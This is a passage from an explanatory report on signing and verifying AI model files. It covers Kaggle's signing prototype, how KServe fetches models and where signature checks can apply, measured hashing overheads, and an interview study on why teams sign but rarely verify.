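The example in the instructions is Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but the user still relies on NVIDIA for the claim that the model came from Meta.

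Google has worked on signing for Kaggle, its site where anyone can share models and datasets. In April 2025, Google planned to build the signing library into the upload process of model registries (Google, 2025). OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle would sign each upload automatically under the uploader's Kaggle identity.

It is unclear whether ordinary Kaggle users ever got this feature. OpenSSF says in one place that it "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but elsewhere calls the work an experiment. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) also described the Kaggle work as a prototype in July 2025. Pearcy was writing for HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS.

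Automatic signing would mainly help by getting many more models signed, since publishers would have no keys to manage and nothing extra to do. OpenSSF is too optimistic in claiming that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a fake account, because the system would also sign an impostor's upload under the impostor's account name.

### From storage to a running model

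Companies that run models for many users often start them automatically, with nobody there to type a verification command. Many use Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of computers, and KServe, a platform for running models on it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined four ways in which KServe can fetch a model:

| How the model arrives | Can a check before startup cover its contents? | Status in July 2026 |
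|---|---|---|
| In a container image that runs beside the model server | Yes | Available |
| In a container image attached as a read-only folder | Yes | Available |
| In a container image that KServe's own downloader unpacks | No | Under review |
| As loose files from cloud storage or Hugging Face | No | Available, and the most common |

Kubernetes can check a request to start a program against the company's rules. If the request identifies a container image by its digest, a rule can require a trusted signature on that digest, and Kubernetes will then fetch exactly the image that was signed. For loose files, the request contains only an address. KServe's downloader fetches the files after the check, so whoever controls the address can change them in between. Kliukovkin therefore argues that the downloader itself has to verify the files.

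He measured how much time this would add, using files the size of models with 7 and 70 billion weights:

| Size | Download only | Hash while downloading | Hash after downloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s (7.0% longer) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s (53.4% longer) |

The test computer had 32 GB of memory, so much of the 14 GB file could still be in memory when the second pass began. The 140 GB file was too big to fit, so the computer had to read it from disk again. At the disk's top speed of about 131 MB per second, that takes 18 minutes, which is most of the extra 20 minutes. A separate pass would take a different amount of time on other hardware, but hashing during the download should add almost no time wherever the processor can hash faster than the data arrives.

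Kliukovkin did not measure the signature check itself. Meiklejohn and colleagues' figure of about 6 milliseconds suggests that it would add very little.

Companies may also adopt the attached image because it makes later starts faster. Kubernetes keeps a copy on the computer, so restarting the 140 GB model took 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes to download the loose files again. The first start took about twice as long as a plain download, but by the second start the image had taken less total time. Companies that switched for speed could also check the model before startup, although current checking tools need special configuration to find images attached this way.

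Automatic signature checking for loose files in KServe is still only a proposal, written by Kliukovkin. It has two settings. "Enforce" stops the model from starting if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the verifier crashes. "Warn" starts the model anyway and reports the problem. Kliukovkin says that warning gives no protection, and he intends it only as a temporary step while a company gets its existing models signed.

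Enforcing signature checks also lets an attacker who can delete a signature file from storage stop the company's model from starting. Kliukovkin considers this better than running unverified weights. His proposal does not yet handle Hugging Face addresses well when their contents can change.

A separate add-on, included in a Red Hat product, can already verify OMS signatures on Kubernetes. An administrator has to mark each program that needs the check. The add-on examines files already in place and has no information about how KServe downloaded them.

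### Why people sign without checking

Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations. All 18 said that their teams signed their finished products, but far fewer checked signatures along the way:

| What the team handles | Teams that sign it | Teams that check the signature |
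|---|---|---|
| Code changes by their own staff | 14 | 3 |
| The output of the build system | 14 | 2 |
| Components from outside | Does not apply | 3, all optionally |

The table counts interviewees, some of whom worked for the same organisation. One interviewee said of his team's signed commits, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."

Managing keys was the most common difficulty, raised by ten people. Six mentioned trouble fitting signing into existing systems, and five mentioned a lack of expertise. Several recommended Sigstore because it removes the need to manage long-lived keys, but easier signing doesn't give anyone a reason to check signatures.

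Six people said the lack of checking was itself a problem. One company had signed its container images from the start and knew of no customer who verified them. Others doubted that a stranger's signature was worth checking and preferred to review the code, scan it for known problems or rebuild it from source. That is reasonable for software, but users of model weights have no code to review and often can't rebuild the file.

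The sample is small, and the researchers recruited many interviewees through a cloud-computing conference and their own contacts. Most worked on security products or in security teams, so the average company probably checks even less. No question was specifically about models.

On an open registry, users have another reason not to check signatures. If only one model in a thousand is signed, a program that requires signatures will reject the other 999. If the program also accepts unsigned models, an attacker can leave the signature out. Publishers have little reason to sign while so few users check.

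A company can avoid this by starting with models it controls. Kliukovkin's proposal would let administrators enforce signatures one team at a time, beginning with a team that runs only models the company has signed itself. For a model from Hugging Face, the company could examine the files once and sign an internal copy, as six of the interviewees said their teams did with outside software. The model server could then require the company's signature even if the original publisher never signed the model.
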